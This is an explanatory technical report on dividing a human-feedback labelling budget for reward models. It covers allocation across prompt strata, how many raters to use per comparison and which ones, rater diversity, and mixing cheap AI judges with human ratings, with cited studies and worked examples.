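Shen and colleagues tested D-optimal selection on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness prompts, with responses from three open language models. In each round they drew 500 prompts with ten responses each, which gave 22,500 possible pairs. A selection rule picked between 125 and 1,000 of these for labelling, and the researchers retrained the reward model. Of eight rules, including ones based on uncertainty scores, the two D-optimal versions produced the reward models that ranked unseen responses best, and they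 gave the most stable results. Small batches with frequent retraining worked better than large ones. The labels came from existing reward models, not people, so the experiment left out much of the inconsistency of human raters.

The reward model was also a small network on top of fixed features, which suits the theory. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) likewise freezes the language model and trains only the final scoring layer, because its guarantees no longer hold if the features change during training. Developers usually train the whole model, but they can still use the criterion as a guide by recomputing the features after each round. *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) extends the same design to choosing raters together with conversations.

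### Dividing the budget by learning curves

A developer can avoid assumptions about features by measuring how quickly errors fall as labels arrive. In many machine-learning tasks, this learning curve roughly follows a power law:

error in stratum h = aₕ × nₕ^(−b)

The number aₕ sets the height of the curve and b its steepness. At b = 1, doubling the labels halves the error. At b = 0.3, it removes only 19% of it. Assume for now that b is the same everywhere and that labels in one stratum do not affect the others. The developer wants to minimise the error over all prompts, Σₕ Wₕaₕnₕ^(−b), at a cost of exactly B = Σₕ cₕnₕ. With a Lagrange multiplier λ, as in the classical derivation, the condition for each stratum is

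−bWₕaₕnₕ^(−b−1) + λcₕ = 0

and solving it for nₕ gives

nₕ ∝ (Wₕaₕ/cₕ)^(1/(b+1))

At b = 1 the exponent is ½, and the rule becomes nₕ ∝ √(Wₕaₕ/cₕ). The price enters as it does in the classical rule, which can be written as nₕ ∝ √(Wₕ²Sₕ²/cₕ), but the share of prompts, Wₕ, is no longer squared. When strata are measured independently, chance errors in one can cancel those in another, so a small stratum adds very little to the variance of the average. A reward model's wrong scores do not cancel in this way, because a good coding answer to one user does not help another who gets a bad medical answer. The training rule therefore gives small strata a larger share of the feedback than the classical rule does, other things being equal.

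Flatter curves concentrate more of the budget in the strata where labels are most useful per dollar. Doubling the labels in a stratum cuts the value of the next one to a quarter at b = 1 but only to 41% at b = 0.3, so with a flatter curve the developer gains by buying more labels in the most useful stratum before switching to another. As b approaches zero, the number of labels in each stratum becomes directly proportional to Wₕaₕ/cₕ.

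For the running example, suppose the error rates in the original table (10%, 20%, 20% and 50%) come from a pilot model trained on equally many labels from each stratum. The heights aₕ are then in the same proportions. If the developer spends the full $48,700 on a new training set, the rules give:

| | Cost-optimal for estimating | Learning curves, b = 1 | Learning curves, b = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
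| Everyday conversation | 21,000 | 10,816 | 19,020 |
| Coding | 5,000 | 4,571 | 5,054 |
| Medical and legal advice | 450 | 970 | 465 |
| Dangerous requests | 125 | 1,022 | 504 |

With flat curves, the estimation rule is a good approximation for three of the four strata. Using it for training would raise the overall error by only 1.3%, compared with 3.8% for proportional allocation and 45% for equal allocation. But the error on dangerous requests would be 52% higher than under the learning-curve rule. With steep curves, the estimation rule would also do badly overall, with an error 83% above the minimum, compared with 72% for proportional allocation.

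The calculation is fragile for dangerous requests, where it matters most. An error rate of 50% is chance level, so the pilot model may not have learned anything about these requests yet, and a power law applies only once learning has begun. The 50% is therefore a poor guide to how quickly labels would help.

aₕ should also exclude errors that would remain however many labels the developer buys. If expert disagreement caused 15 of the 20 percentage points of error in medical and legal advice, more labels could remove only the other 5. At b = 1, the stratum would then get about 580 labels instead of 970.

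Rolf and colleagues use a more general curve, which adds such a fixed error and a third term that falls with the *total* number of labels. The third term represents what a group gains from other groups' data. If all groups have the same curve, the best allocation gives minorities a larger share of the labels than their share of the population. By the formula above, a group with 10% of the population gets 25% of the labels at b = 1 and 16% at b = 0.3. When labels cost the same, the third term does not change the allocation, because every label adds equally to the total. When prices differ, it shifts labels towards the cheaper groups, where a dollar buys more of them.

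### Slice Tuner

*Slice Tuner* (Tae and Whang, 2021) was an early system to use learning curves in practice, for ordinary classification models. It fits a separate curve, with its own steepness, to each stratum, or "slice". A solver then finds how much data to buy for each stratum to minimise the sum of the predicted losses plus a penalty for strata whose loss is above average. The loss is a measure of error that also takes into account how confident the model was.

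To fit the curves, Slice Tuner trains models on random subsets of ten sizes and tests each model on every stratum. It gives results from small subsets less weight because they are noisy, and it averages five fitted curves. Each subset contains the same fraction of every stratum, so each trained model provides a point on every curve. This made the process 11 to 12 times faster than varying one stratum at a time, with about the same accuracy.

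Tae and Whang tested the system on clothing images (Fashion-MNIST), a mixture of clothing and handwritten digits (Mixed-MNIST), photographs of faces (UTKFace) and census records (AdultCensus). They compared it with buying equal numbers for every stratum and with topping strata up to equal totals. When all strata start with the same amount of data, the two baselines are identical:

| Dataset | Strata | Examples bought | Loss before | Loss, equal allocation | Loss, Slice Tuner |
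|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 10 | 3,000 | 0.472 | 0.355 | 0.341 |
| Mixed-MNIST | 20 | 3,000 | 0.301 | 0.240 | 0.235 |
| UTKFace | 8 | 3,000 | 0.562 | 0.554 | 0.547 |
| AdultCensus | 4 | 300 | 0.263 | 0.257 | 0.253 |

With Slice Tuner, the loss was 1% to 4% lower than under equal allocation, and the average gap between a stratum's loss and the overall loss was 5% to 25% smaller. When learning curves are flat, even a small reduction in loss can cost a lot of money because it takes much more data. On Mixed-MNIST, the baselines needed 15% to 100% more data to match Slice Tuner.

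The curves were visibly erratic when each clothing category started with only 30 images, but using them to allocate 500 more still gave a lower loss than equal allocation (0.475 compared with 0.508). The system needs only to rank the strata roughly by how much they would gain, and it can correct its curves as data arrive. Correction helped when the clothing budget was 6,000 images. Allocating it all at once gave a loss of 0.327, while allocating it over several rounds and refitting the curves gave 0.300 to 0.304. The single-round version put 2,203 images into one category, which received 1,239 to 1,495 in the multi-round versions.

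Refitting also deals with dependence between strata. In one experiment, Tae and Whang added only photographs of white men to the face dataset. The loss rose for most other groups but fell for white women, whose photographs were similar to those added. These effects grew as the groups became more unequal in size, so Slice Tuner limits how far the ratio of the largest stratum to the smallest may change before it fits new curves.

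The results support allocation by learning curves over equal allocation, but they don't show whether it beats proportional allocation. Tae and Whang dismissed proportional allocation without testing it, on the grounds that it does not correct imbalances. They also gave every stratum the same weight in the objective and tested on 500 examples from each. A developer who weights strata by what users ask would need a different objective. Preference labels are also noisier than clothing labels.

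### Labels that help or harm other tasks

The clearest sign of transfer in reward models comes from code. *CodeScaler* (2026) describes a reward model trained only on code. On RM-Bench, a test of reward models, it scored higher than the general-purpose 8-billion-parameter Skywork model on code (76.9 against 73.6), chat (83.0 against 80.6) and mathematics (79.9 against 75.0). *Omni-Reward* (2025) found that a model trained on preferences about text, images and video together generalised better across tasks than models trained on one kind. Neither result shows how performance changes as a domain's share of the training data rises from, say, 10% to 30%, which an allocation rule would need.

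Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026) come closer to testing this in *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*. They took 155,577 comparisons from Arena, a website where people compare AI answers, and tried to train a reward model for science, mathematics and coding. When every comparison counted equally, the loss on unseen technical comparisons was 0.663. Guessing 50% every time would give 0.693, so the model had learned very little about the technical domain from the general data.

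The researchers then learned a separate weight for every comparison. They trained the model, calculated how the loss on a technical target set would change if each comparison counted slightly more, adjusted the weights and repeated. This lowered the loss to 0.557 without changing any labels. In another test, data that Arena had flagged as coming from bots or hostile users made the model worse, and learned weights almost always undid the damage. Adding labels of the wrong kind can therefore harm a model, which a learning curve that only falls cannot represent.

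Driss and colleagues also tested how best to use a limited supply of technical comparisons alongside 33,000 general ones. At every budget they tried, the best plan was to reserve 250 technical comparisons for setting the weights and train on the rest. A developer could use the learned weights to decide what to buy next, spending more on strata whose comparisons receive high weights. Driss and colleagues did not test this, and weights for existing data do not account for diminishing returns on new labels.

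*Olmo 3* (2025), the report on an open language model, describes experiments that varied the mixture of prompts used for direct preference optimization. The developers started with 100,000 comparisons, with AI-generated preferences and prompts drawn almost uniformly from a pool. For each domain in turn, they then combined 50,000 of these comparisons with 50,000 from that domain. Mixtures that they adjusted by hand beat random sampling. But extra prompts from a domain did not consistently improve the scores in that domain, because the two responses in a comparison did not always differ in a way that taught the relevant skill. This fits the formula for Fisher information, which depends on the difference between the responses and not on the topic of the prompt.

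*AutoMixAlign* (Corrado, Katz-Samuels and colleagues, 2025) automated the adjustment. The method first trains a specialist model on each task and records its loss. While training a single general model, it samples most often from the task where the general model's loss most exceeds the specialist's. Subtracting the specialist's loss separates errors that the model could still learn to avoid from those that remain even with dedicated training. The method improved average performance by up to 9.42% over uniform mixing. However, it divides training time among labels that the developer already owns, and cannot determine in advance which labels to buy.

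Simple quotas remain in use as well. *RM-OPD* (2026) trains its reward model on mathematics, code and safety in equal parts.

Interference is better documented in the later stage, when the language model learns from rewards. *Advancing General-Purpose Reasoning Models with Modular Gradient Surgery* (2026) trained models on one domain and then on another. A model that learned mathematics before chat ended 9.6 points lower on chat than one trained on chat alone, while learning chat first lowered the mathematics score by only 1.3 points. Mixing the domains seems to do less damage. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) replaced half of the mathematics prompts with chat prompts and kept the gains in mathematics while adding most of those in chat. In *To Mix or To Merge* (2026), training on several domains helped on 16 of 30 competition problems, hurt on 11 and made no difference on three, which could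 easily be chance. These studies changed what the language model was trained on, so their figures cannot be applied to buying comparisons.

### Example answers or comparisons?

It also costs money to collect the example answers that a language model first learns to imitate, in a step called supervised fine-tuning. In *Scaling Near-Optimal SFT-RL Annotation Budget Allocation from Small to Large LLMs*, Wang, Verma and colleagues (2026) studied how to split a budget between these answers and the data for the later stage, which was direct preference optimization in most experiments. They tried giving example answers 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the budget. The tasks were mathematics, instruction following, summarisation and helpfulness, with models of up to 14 billion parameters and budgets of up to 15,000 examples.

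For most tasks, the splits that scored within 10% of the best spanned 55% to 75% of the possible range. This near-optimal span generally grew with the size of the model. In tests on mathematics, it also grew when example answers cost up to ten times as much as comparisons. Splits that worked for a small model usually worked for a larger one from the same family. The midpoint of the small model's near-optimal span scored within 5% of the larger model's best in 94.3% of cases.

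A developer can therefore find a reasonable split with five cheap training runs. But the 10% tolerance is generous. If the best split scores 80, one that scores 72 still counts as near-optimal. The range is wider for large models partly because their scores are higher, so 10% allows a larger difference in points. The findings do not cover budgets below 5,000 examples, which Wang and colleagues excluded because the results were too noisy. They also trained and tested on the same kind of task, whereas the strata in the running example share one budget and train one general model.

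### More prompts or more responses?

In the last stage of training, the developer also chooses how many responses the language model writes to each prompt for the reward model to score. Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, derived a limit on the gap between the measured reward and the true one. With n prompts and K responses to each, the part due to sampling is proportional to

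√(1/n) + √(1/(nK))

More responses per prompt shrink only the second term. With 10,000 scored responses, one response to each of 10,000 prompts gives 0.020, and ten responses to each of 1,000 prompts give 0.042. If every response takes the same compute, one per prompt is best. Several can be better when reading a prompt takes more compute than writing another response. The optimal K is the ratio of the two amounts of compute to the power ⅔, so a ratio of 8 gives four responses. This trade-off concerns compute, since no rater judges these responses.

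Human comparisons affect the limit through the reward model's error. Tang and colleagues bound this part by the typical error on the labelled data times a factor for how far those data differ from the data the model is used on. They don't derive a rule for how many comparisons to buy. For the mix of prompts, the factor is √(Σ q²/p), where q is a stratum's share in use and p is its share of the labels. The sum under the square root also determines the effective sample size in sampling theory.

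In the running example, the factor is 1 for proportional allocation, 1.04 for cost-optimal allocation and 1.49 for equal allocation. The error it multiplies also depends on which labels the developer buys, so an allocation with a lower factor is not necessarily better. If a stratum that users ask about has no labels, p is zero and the factor is infinite. The theory then gives no guarantee for the reward model, however accurate it is on its training data.

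## How many raters should judge each comparison, and which ones?

The allocations so far have used one rating per comparison. If three raters judge each comparison, a developer can rely more on any single result, but the same budget covers only a third as many comparisons.

### The best number of ratings per item

Studies of this choice write N for the number of items, which here are comparisons, and K for the number of ratings per item (the mₕ of the budget sum). Suppose again that the developer wants to estimate the reward model's error rate. Raters disagree about some comparisons, so each comparison has its own probability pᵢ that a rater rejects the reward model's choice. These probabilities differ from one comparison to the next, and their variance is the between-item variance, b. Different raters also give different answers to the same comparison. The average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) measures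 this and is the within-item variance, w. The variance of the estimate is then

V = b/N + w/(NK)

Extra raters shrink only the second term, while extra comparisons shrink both. More comparisons are therefore the better purchase unless a comparison costs money before anyone rates it, for example because an expert has to write the prompt. If c₁ is that cost per item and c₂ is the price of a rating, a budget B pays for N = B/(c₁ + c₂K) items, and the variance becomes

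V = (b + w/K)(c₁ + c₂K) / B

Multiplying out the brackets gives four terms, of which only two depend on K. One of them, bc₂K, grows with K, and the other, wc₁/K, shrinks. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, which happens at

K = √((c₁/c₂) × (w/b))

If an item costs $4, a rating costs $1 and the two variances are equal, the best K is 2, which gives a variance 10% lower than one rater per item for the same money. Four raters per item would give the same variance as one. If items cost nothing, the formula gives K = 0, so the developer should buy one rating per item, the minimum.

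Since K has to be a whole number, a second rater is worth buying only if (c₁/c₂) × (w/b) is more than 2, and a third only if it is more than 6.

In the running example, the developer pays only for labels, so using one rater per comparison gives the most precise estimate of the error rate. If half the variance in labels lay within comparisons, using three raters on each would double the variance of the estimate. Under proportional allocation, the standard error would rise from 0.24 to 0.33 percentage points.

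The developer can estimate w by having a second person rate some of the comparisons. Two raters disagree about a comparison with probability 2pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), so w is half the rate of disagreement. For everyday conversation, the total variance, b + w, is 0.09. If two raters disagreed on 12% of comparisons, w would be 0.06 and b would be 0.03. In that case, a second rater would be worth the money only if preparing a comparison cost more than rating it. Second ratings for 500 conversations would cost $500 and would measure the disagreement rate to within about three percentage points.

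### Why the number of distinct raters matters

The formula treats every rating as independent, but a strict rater is strict on every item, and someone who likes long answers will keep choosing them. If R people share the work equally and represent a wider population, the variance has a third term:

V = b/N + r/R + w/(NK)

Here r is the variance between raters' average judgments, and w now covers only the remaining disagreement. Collecting more comparisons from the same people does not reduce r/R.

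The error from differences between raters can easily be the largest term. Suppose that raters differ in how often they reject the reward model's choices, with a standard deviation of three percentage points. A pool of 30 raters then adds a standard error of 0.55 points, more than twice the 0.24 points from sampling comparisons. The developer would need about 160 raters to make the two equal. The problem is worse in strata that need experts, because experts are scarce. With five physicians, the same differences would add 1.3 points to the error for medical advice, as much as the chance error from all 898 labels under proportional allocation.

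If the same person judges all the systems being compared, some of that rater's habits cancel out. Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, using professional translators who marked errors in machine translations of 181 documents. Fifteen systems translated into German and thirteen into Chinese, and three raters judged every document. The researchers simulated smaller studies by drawing subsets of the ratings. They called a method stable if a repeat study usually agreed on the direction of every significant difference the first had found. Giving all translations of a document to the same rater roughly doubled stability for German, compared with assigning translations freely.

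Comparisons for reward models already have this protection because the same person judges both responses, so that person's strictness cannot favour either one. A rater's preference for long answers can still bias the comparison.

The evidence on how to divide the work among raters is less clear. For German, rankings were more stable when raters did equal amounts, as the r/R term predicts, but for Chinese they were more stable when a few raters did most of the work. Riley and colleagues attribute the Chinese result to noisy judgments of individual documents and still recommend equal shares.

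### Evidence for one rating on more items

Riley and colleagues also compared rating n documents once each with rating n/2 documents twice each. Single ratings gave more stable rankings in both languages, partly because much of the disagreement between raters about individual documents averaged out across documents, even without second ratings. For two raters of the same Chinese translations, agreement between their rankings was only 0.29 on a typical single document but 0.85 over all the documents they shared, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 means identical rankings.

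This result comes from experts who knew the task well, and the study did not test more than two ratings per item. Riley and colleagues mention a 2015 study of crowd workers that needed at least 15 ratings per item to score individual translations accurately.

Spreading ratings also did better in a study of emotion labels. Wen, Zhang and Tan (2026), in *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting*, predicted how a group of raters would label the emotion in the next turn of a conversation, given some raters' labels for the current turn. They compared spreading the ratings as evenly as possible with using three ratings for some turns and none for the rest. They tested both plans on three collections of conversations, with five budgets from an average of 0.5 to 2.5 ratings per turn. The even plan gave better forecasts in all 15 combinations of collection and budget, and the difference was significant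 in 14.

Diminishing returns are a likely reason. In a separate test, the researchers predicted one rater's label from other raters' labels for the same turn. In one collection, the first label multiplied the typical probability given to the correct answer by 1.8, and the second multiplied it by 1.25. The increases were smaller in a collection of service conversations (1.20 and 1.07).

### Evidence for many ratings on fewer items

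Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Forest vs Tree*. They asked how many ratings it takes to show that one model matches human judgments better than another. They fitted statistical distributions to five sets of human ratings and generated artificial data from them. One simulated model answered just as the human raters did, while random noise made the other worse. Both models answered each item K times. The researchers tried total budgets of 100 to 50,000 ratings, with K between 1 and 500, and looked for the smallest budget that gave a statistically significant difference.

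The answer depended on the metric used to score the models. Accuracy is the share of items on which the model's most common answer matches the raters'. Total variation compares the full distributions of answers, so a model scores worse if it always answers "safe" when 40% of raters chose "unsafe".

| Ratings | Accuracy: smallest budget | Accuracy: best K | Total variation: smallest budget | Total variation: best K |
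|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity (social media comments) | 2,500 | 1 | 1,000 | 120 |
| DICES (safety of chatbot conversations) | 1,000 | 1 | 500 | 80 |
| D3code (offensive comments, 21 countries) | 2,500 | 2 | 1,000 | 140 |
| JobsQ1 (tweets about work, 5 categories) | 250 | 1 | 250 | 40 |
| JobsQ3 (tweets about work, 12 categories) | 500 | 100 | 250 | 240 |

Total variation needed the fewest ratings or tied for the fewest on every dataset, always with far more than ten raters per item. This result is the basis for the paper's conclusion that the smallest sufficient budget almost always used more than ten raters per item. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (Homan, Korn and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that even five to ten responses per item are too few for many common metrics.

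However, the best plans in the table use very few items. On DICES, 500 ratings at 80 per item cover about six conversations, and on JobsQ3 the whole budget goes to a single tweet. This can work because the simulation mixes the same proportion of noise into the worse model's answers on every item. A real model might be worse only on medical questions, and a test with six conversations could easily miss that. The advantage of large panels also depends on the statistic. At the same budgets, total variation had its narrowest confidence intervals with only one to eight ratings per item.

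The simulation also treated raters as independent. Pandita, Welty and colleagues removed this assumption in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) by resampling real ratings. DICES suits this because the same 123 people rated all 350 of its conversations. The researchers first drew new raters for each conversation, which ignores each rater's habits, and then drew one group and used it for every conversation.

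Using the same group of raters throughout raised the best panel size (K) for a measure similar to total variation from 40 to 100, the largest value tested. The total number of ratings needed stayed at 1,000, but rose from 1,000 to 2,500 when the two models were more alike. For accuracy, the best K was 40 under both methods, with a budget of 5,000 ratings. The earlier simulation had found K = 1 and 1,000 ratings for the same dataset, so the best panel size for accuracy depends heavily on how researchers simulate the ratings.

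The rise from 40 to 100 does not show that every conversation needs 100 ratings. When the same K people rate every item, K is also the total number of raters, so R = K in the formula above. With 1,000 ratings, the variance is then smallest at

K = √(1,000 × r/b)

which is 10 if the variance between raters is a tenth of the variance between items. A large K helps here partly because it brings in more people. A developer who gives different conversations to different people can have hundreds of raters with only one or two ratings per conversation.

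The Toxicity data are closer to this arrangement because each group of raters judged a batch of 20 comments. When the researchers accounted for the batches, the budget needed for accuracy rose from 500 to 2,500 ratings, but the best K stayed at 1.

### The target explains most of the conflict

Riley and colleagues wanted to rank systems by their average quality, while total variation measures how opinion divides on each item. A single rating per item is enough to estimate an average but cannot show disagreement. Suppose all raters in one dataset prefer response A on half the comparisons and response B on the other half, while raters in a second dataset split evenly on every comparison. With one rating per comparison, both datasets show 50% of votes for A, so they are indistinguishable. With two ratings per comparison, raters never disagree in the first dataset and disagree half the time in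 the second.

Measuring how people split on a particular item takes many more ratings. If 70% of people prefer A, the share who prefer it in a panel of ten is typically off by 14 percentage points. With 100 raters, the typical error is still 5 points.

Korn and Welty (2026), in *Building better AI benchmarks*, likewise recommend adding items when the goal is to check whether a model matches the majority, and adding raters when the goal is to capture the range of opinion.

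Two results do not fully fit this explanation. Accuracy on JobsQ3 was highest with 100 raters, probably because the most common of 12 answers is hard to identify from a few votes. Wen and colleagues tried to predict a full distribution of opinion, yet spreading the ratings still worked better than concentrating them. Their concentrated plan left some turns unrated, but the forecasts that depended on those turns still counted in the evaluation. A study limited to rated items would not have penalised the plan for this.

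### From evaluation to training

All of these experiments except the one on emotion forecasts concern evaluation, and none of them trained a reward model. For training, the Fisher information formula gives a reason to prefer more comparisons to more ratings of each one. Three ratings of one pair of responses provide three times as much information about one combination of features, while three different pairs can provide information about three combinations. Suppose a reward model has 3,072 features in its last layer and the budget is 5,000 judgments. Three raters per comparison would cover at most 1,667 comparisons, too few to determine all the weights from the data alone, whereas 5,000 different comparisons could determine them.

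Training can capture disagreement between raters even with one rating per comparison. If 70% of people prefer warm answers to brief ones, many single votes on similar comparisons will also split about 70 to 30. The Bradley-Terry model then learns a reward difference of 0.85, which corresponds to a 70% preference. A developer who buys several votes per comparison and keeps only the majority choice loses this information, because a 51% preference and a unanimous one become the same label. Training then pushes the rewards for the two answers further apart than people's preferences justify.

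It therefore makes sense to buy mostly single ratings from many people for training and a small set of panel ratings for testing. In the running example, 20 ratings on each of 100 everyday conversations would cost $2,000, or 4% of the budget.

### Which rater to ask

Raters also differ in how reliably they pick the better response. Researchers usually model this by giving each rater a number β, which multiplies the difference in reward in the Bradley-Terry formula. A rater with β = 0 chooses at random, and one with a very high β almost always picks the response with the higher reward. *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (2023) used this model to choose which rater, or "teacher", to ask, whereas earlier work on reward learning had chosen only which questions to ask.

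It may seem best always to ask the most reliable person, but *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* proves that this person's answer is not always the most informative. With β in the formula, the Fisher information of a comparison becomes β²p(1 − p) × d dᵀ. For a single feature whose weight is 1, it works out as follows:

| Rater's β | Picks the better response, reward difference 1 | Information | Picks the better response, reward difference 0.2 | Information |
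|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 0.20 | 55% | 0.01 |
| 2.4 | 92% | 0.44 | 62% | 0.05 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.17 | 73% | 0.20 |

The most reliable rater nearly always picks the better response whether the difference in quality is 1 or 2, so their choice shows which response is better but very little about how much better it is. A less reliable rater makes more mistakes the closer the responses are, so how often they make mistakes shows how large the difference is. For close calls, though, the most reliable rater is by far the most informative. A developer who knew the raters' β values would therefore send close comparisons to the best raters and clearer ones to the others.

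The paper concludes that lawyers should not be the only people to judge legal answers, because people from other fields may offer valuable insights. The theorem gives only weak support for this, because it assumes that raters share the same preferences, differ in how often they make mistakes, and make fewer mistakes as the difference in quality grows. Someone without legal training may prefer a confident wrong answer every time, which no value of β can represent.

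### Experiments with choosing raters

*Active teacher selection for reward learning* (2023) tested an algorithm that queried raters to learn what to recommend in a conference recommendation task. The algorithm earned more reward when it could choose which rater to ask than when it got one at random. With randomly assigned raters, it typically failed to identify the best option.

The dual active learning method chooses the comparison and the rater together. It allows a rater's β to depend on the topic, so the same person can be reliable on music and unreliable on economics. The method repeats four steps:

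1. For every available comparison and rater, calculate how much the answer would increase the determinant of the information matrix, which is the D-optimal criterion.
2. Choose the pair with the largest increase.
3. Ask that rater to judge that comparison.
4. Update the reward model and start again.

The researchers first tested the method in a simulation with 20 raters, five types of question and a budget for 1,000 of 10,000 possible comparisons. The average error in the estimated weights was 1.25 when the method chose both comparisons and raters, 1.48 when it chose only the comparisons, 2.16 when it chose only the raters and 3.30 when it chose neither. Choosing comparisons therefore reduced the error more than choosing raters did, and choosing both reduced it most. The method kept its advantage when the researchers gave it β values that were too high, but they did not test values that were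 too low.

A second experiment used 42,306 comparisons from the PRISM dataset. The researchers sorted raters into 14 groups and questions into 22 topics, then used up to 5,000 judgments to train the last layer of a reward model based on Gemma-7b. They tested the reward models on public benchmarks and on choosing among the two to four responses PRISM provides for each question. The table shows the results when the method selected judgments in batches of 50.

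| Chosen by the method | Accuracy, easy chat | Accuracy, hard chat | Accuracy, Python code | Human score of selected responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons and raters | 90.6% | 90.6% | 58.0% | 69.7 |
| Raters only | 83.1% | 86.8% | 52.8% | 69.3 |
| Comparisons only | 81.9% | 83.4% | 56.8% | 68.4 |
| Neither | 79.0% | 85.0% | 53.4% | 68.7 |

Choosing both was best in every column, but it raised the human score by only one point over random selection, and by half a point with batches of 100. Choosing only the comparisons gave a lower human score than random selection at both batch sizes, although it had clearly helped in the simulation.

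The experiment probably overstates what a developer would gain. Each PRISM comparison has only one real rater, so the data do not show how a different group would have answered. According to the paper, the answers follow its own model of raters, which favours a method built on that model. The researchers also estimated the β values from preference data before the selection began. A developer without such data would have to buy some first to estimate 308 values, one for each combination of 14 groups and 22 topics. To make the estimation possible, the researchers assumed that all groups are equally reliable on one of the topics. The method also ignores prices, so it would treat a $16 legal judgment and a $1 conversation judgment as equally expensive.

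### Raters from different groups

Differences between raters can reflect values or experience as well as mistakes, particularly in judgments of safety and offence. If the pool of raters differs from the population that the developer wants to represent, collecting more ratings from the same pool will not correct the average. Suppose that 60% of women and 40% of men find a certain kind of response harmful. In a pool of 30 women and 70 men, 46% of raters will find it harmful, compared with 50% of a population with equal numbers of women and men.

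The developer can remove the bias by treating groups of raters as strata and giving the averages for women and men equal weight, but this makes the estimate less precise. By the formula for effective sample size, the 100 raters give about as much precision as 84 from a balanced pool. The developer can avoid that loss by recruiting a balanced pool from the start. D3code did this with 4,309 raters from 21 countries, balanced by gender and age.

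A developer cannot balance a group of raters on every background trait at once, and many traits may not matter. In *Who and What?*, Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026) analysed over 205,000 ratings of harmful language from four datasets. Using a statistical model that accounted for how strict or lenient each rater generally was, they tested whether background still explained any differences in ratings. In two of the datasets, no background trait had a clear effect by itself. Traits mattered in combination with each other or with the content of the text. For example, hateful words affected older people's ratings more than younger people's, and women appeared to give more severe ratings to texts containing slurs related to prostitution.

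The researchers then split the D3code raters at random into two similar halves and analysed each half separately. Only about half the effects appeared in both. A few members of a group are therefore a poor guide to the group's opinion, and a pattern found in one pool of raters may not appear in another. In another dataset, one apparent effect of religion seems to have arisen because Hindu raters happened to receive many texts with slang and misspellings.

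These results support recruiting particular raters for particular content. Maurer and colleagues suggest that many women from different backgrounds should judge texts with slurs against women, while less controversial texts may not need a special panel. In the running example, the developer could use a general pool for most everyday conversations and pay for targeted recruitment only where the content concerns a specific group.

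### Selecting for agreement can remove dissent

Developers often judge raters by how well they agree with others, which can exclude people whose disagreement is legitimate. The dual active learning method has the same weakness because it assumes that all raters share one reward function. It can therefore model a group with different values only as unreliable, with a low β. If the group's preferences are the opposite of the majority's, its estimated β will be close to zero. The method then treats the group's answers as almost uninformative and stops collecting them.

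Majority voting has a similar effect, which gets stronger with more raters. Suppose a response insults a group that makes up 10% of raters. Everyone in the group considers it harmful, and so do 20% of the others, or 28% of raters overall. With three randomly chosen raters, the majority will call the response harmful 19% of the time. With fifteen, that falls to 3%. The larger panel measures the majority's opinion more accurately, but it also more often overrules the people who experience the insult most directly.

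Keeping individual votes would show that 28% objected. But if the other 72% preferred the insulting response to a harmless alternative, the reward model would still score it higher. To change that, the developer would have to give the affected group's judgments more weight or train a separate reward model on them.

Developers have good reasons to remove careless raters, and they can look for carelessness without checking whether raters agree with the majority. For example, they can show raters some comparisons again a few weeks later, with the two responses in the opposite order. Someone who chooses at random will contradict themselves about half the time, and someone who always picks the first response will contradict themselves every time. A person with an unusual but settled opinion will mostly give the same answers. Ten repeated comparisons for each of 200 raters would cost $2,000 at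 $1 per comparison. This test doesn't measure whether a consistent opinion is well informed, so for medical or legal questions developers would also need some comparisons whose correct answers experts have already established.

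## When should a cheaper judge replace a human one?

An AI model can judge a comparison for a few cents or less, while a human label in the running example costs between $1 and $16. But AI judgments are usually less accurate, and if a judge's errors are biased in the same direction, buying more of its judgments will not average them out. *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation* (Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues, 2025) shows how to combine a cheap "weak rater" with a costly "strong rater" without inheriting the weak rater's bias. The method estimates an average, such as a reward model's error rate, which is easier than training a model on cheap labels.

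### Correcting the weak rater

Let H be the strong rating and G the weak one. Here H is 1 if a careful human finds that the reward model made an error on a comparison, and 0 otherwise. G is an AI judge's estimate of the probability that the human would find an error. The AI judge rates every comparison, and a human also rates each one with probability p. A comparison then counts as

- G, if no human rated it
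- G + (H − G)/p, if a human did

and the estimate is the average over all comparisons.

Suppose the AI judge gives 0.8, a human would give 0, and the probability p of getting a human rating is 7.5%. The comparison counts as 0.8 in 92.5% of cases and as 0.8 − 0.8/0.075 = −9.87 in the rest. The weighted average is 0, which matches the human rating. The correction therefore removes the bias however bad the AI judge is, but large, infrequent corrections add random error.

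Write V for the variance of the human ratings and m for the weak rater's mean squared error, the average of (H − G)². With T comparisons, the variance of the estimate is

(V − m + m/p) / T

Each comparison costs c_g for the AI judgment plus, on average, p × c_h for the human one, so a budget B pays for T = B/(c_g + p × c_h) comparisons. A higher p makes the corrections less erratic but leaves money for fewer comparisons. The variance is smallest at

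p = √( (c_g/c_h) × m/(V − m) )

This holds only if m is less than V × c_h/(c_h + c_g). Otherwise, a human should rate everything. When AI judgments are very cheap, the condition is close to m < V. Giving every comparison the average human rating would produce a squared error of exactly V, so an AI judge has to do better than that constant guess.

### The same judge in four strata

For dangerous requests in the running example, V is 0.25 and a human label costs $4. Suppose an AI judgment costs 4 cents and has a squared error of 0.09, as it would if the judge were 90% sure of every answer and right 90% of the time. The cost ratio is 0.01, so

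p = √(0.01 × 0.09/0.16) = 0.075

and a human should rate 7.5% of the comparisons. The resulting variance is about 46% of what human ratings alone would give for the same money.

The cost-optimal rule for strata gave dangerous requests 125 human labels, which cost $500. For the same $500, the developer could buy AI judgments on about 1,470 dangerous requests and human ratings on 110 of them. The standard error would fall from 4.5 to 3.0 percentage points. Human ratings would still take up 88% of the budget. But the developer would need a pool of about 294,000 prompts to find that many dangerous requests.

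The table applies the same judge, at the same price and with the same squared error, to every stratum.

| Stratum | Variance of human ratings | Human price | Share that humans rate | Variance, humans only = 100% |
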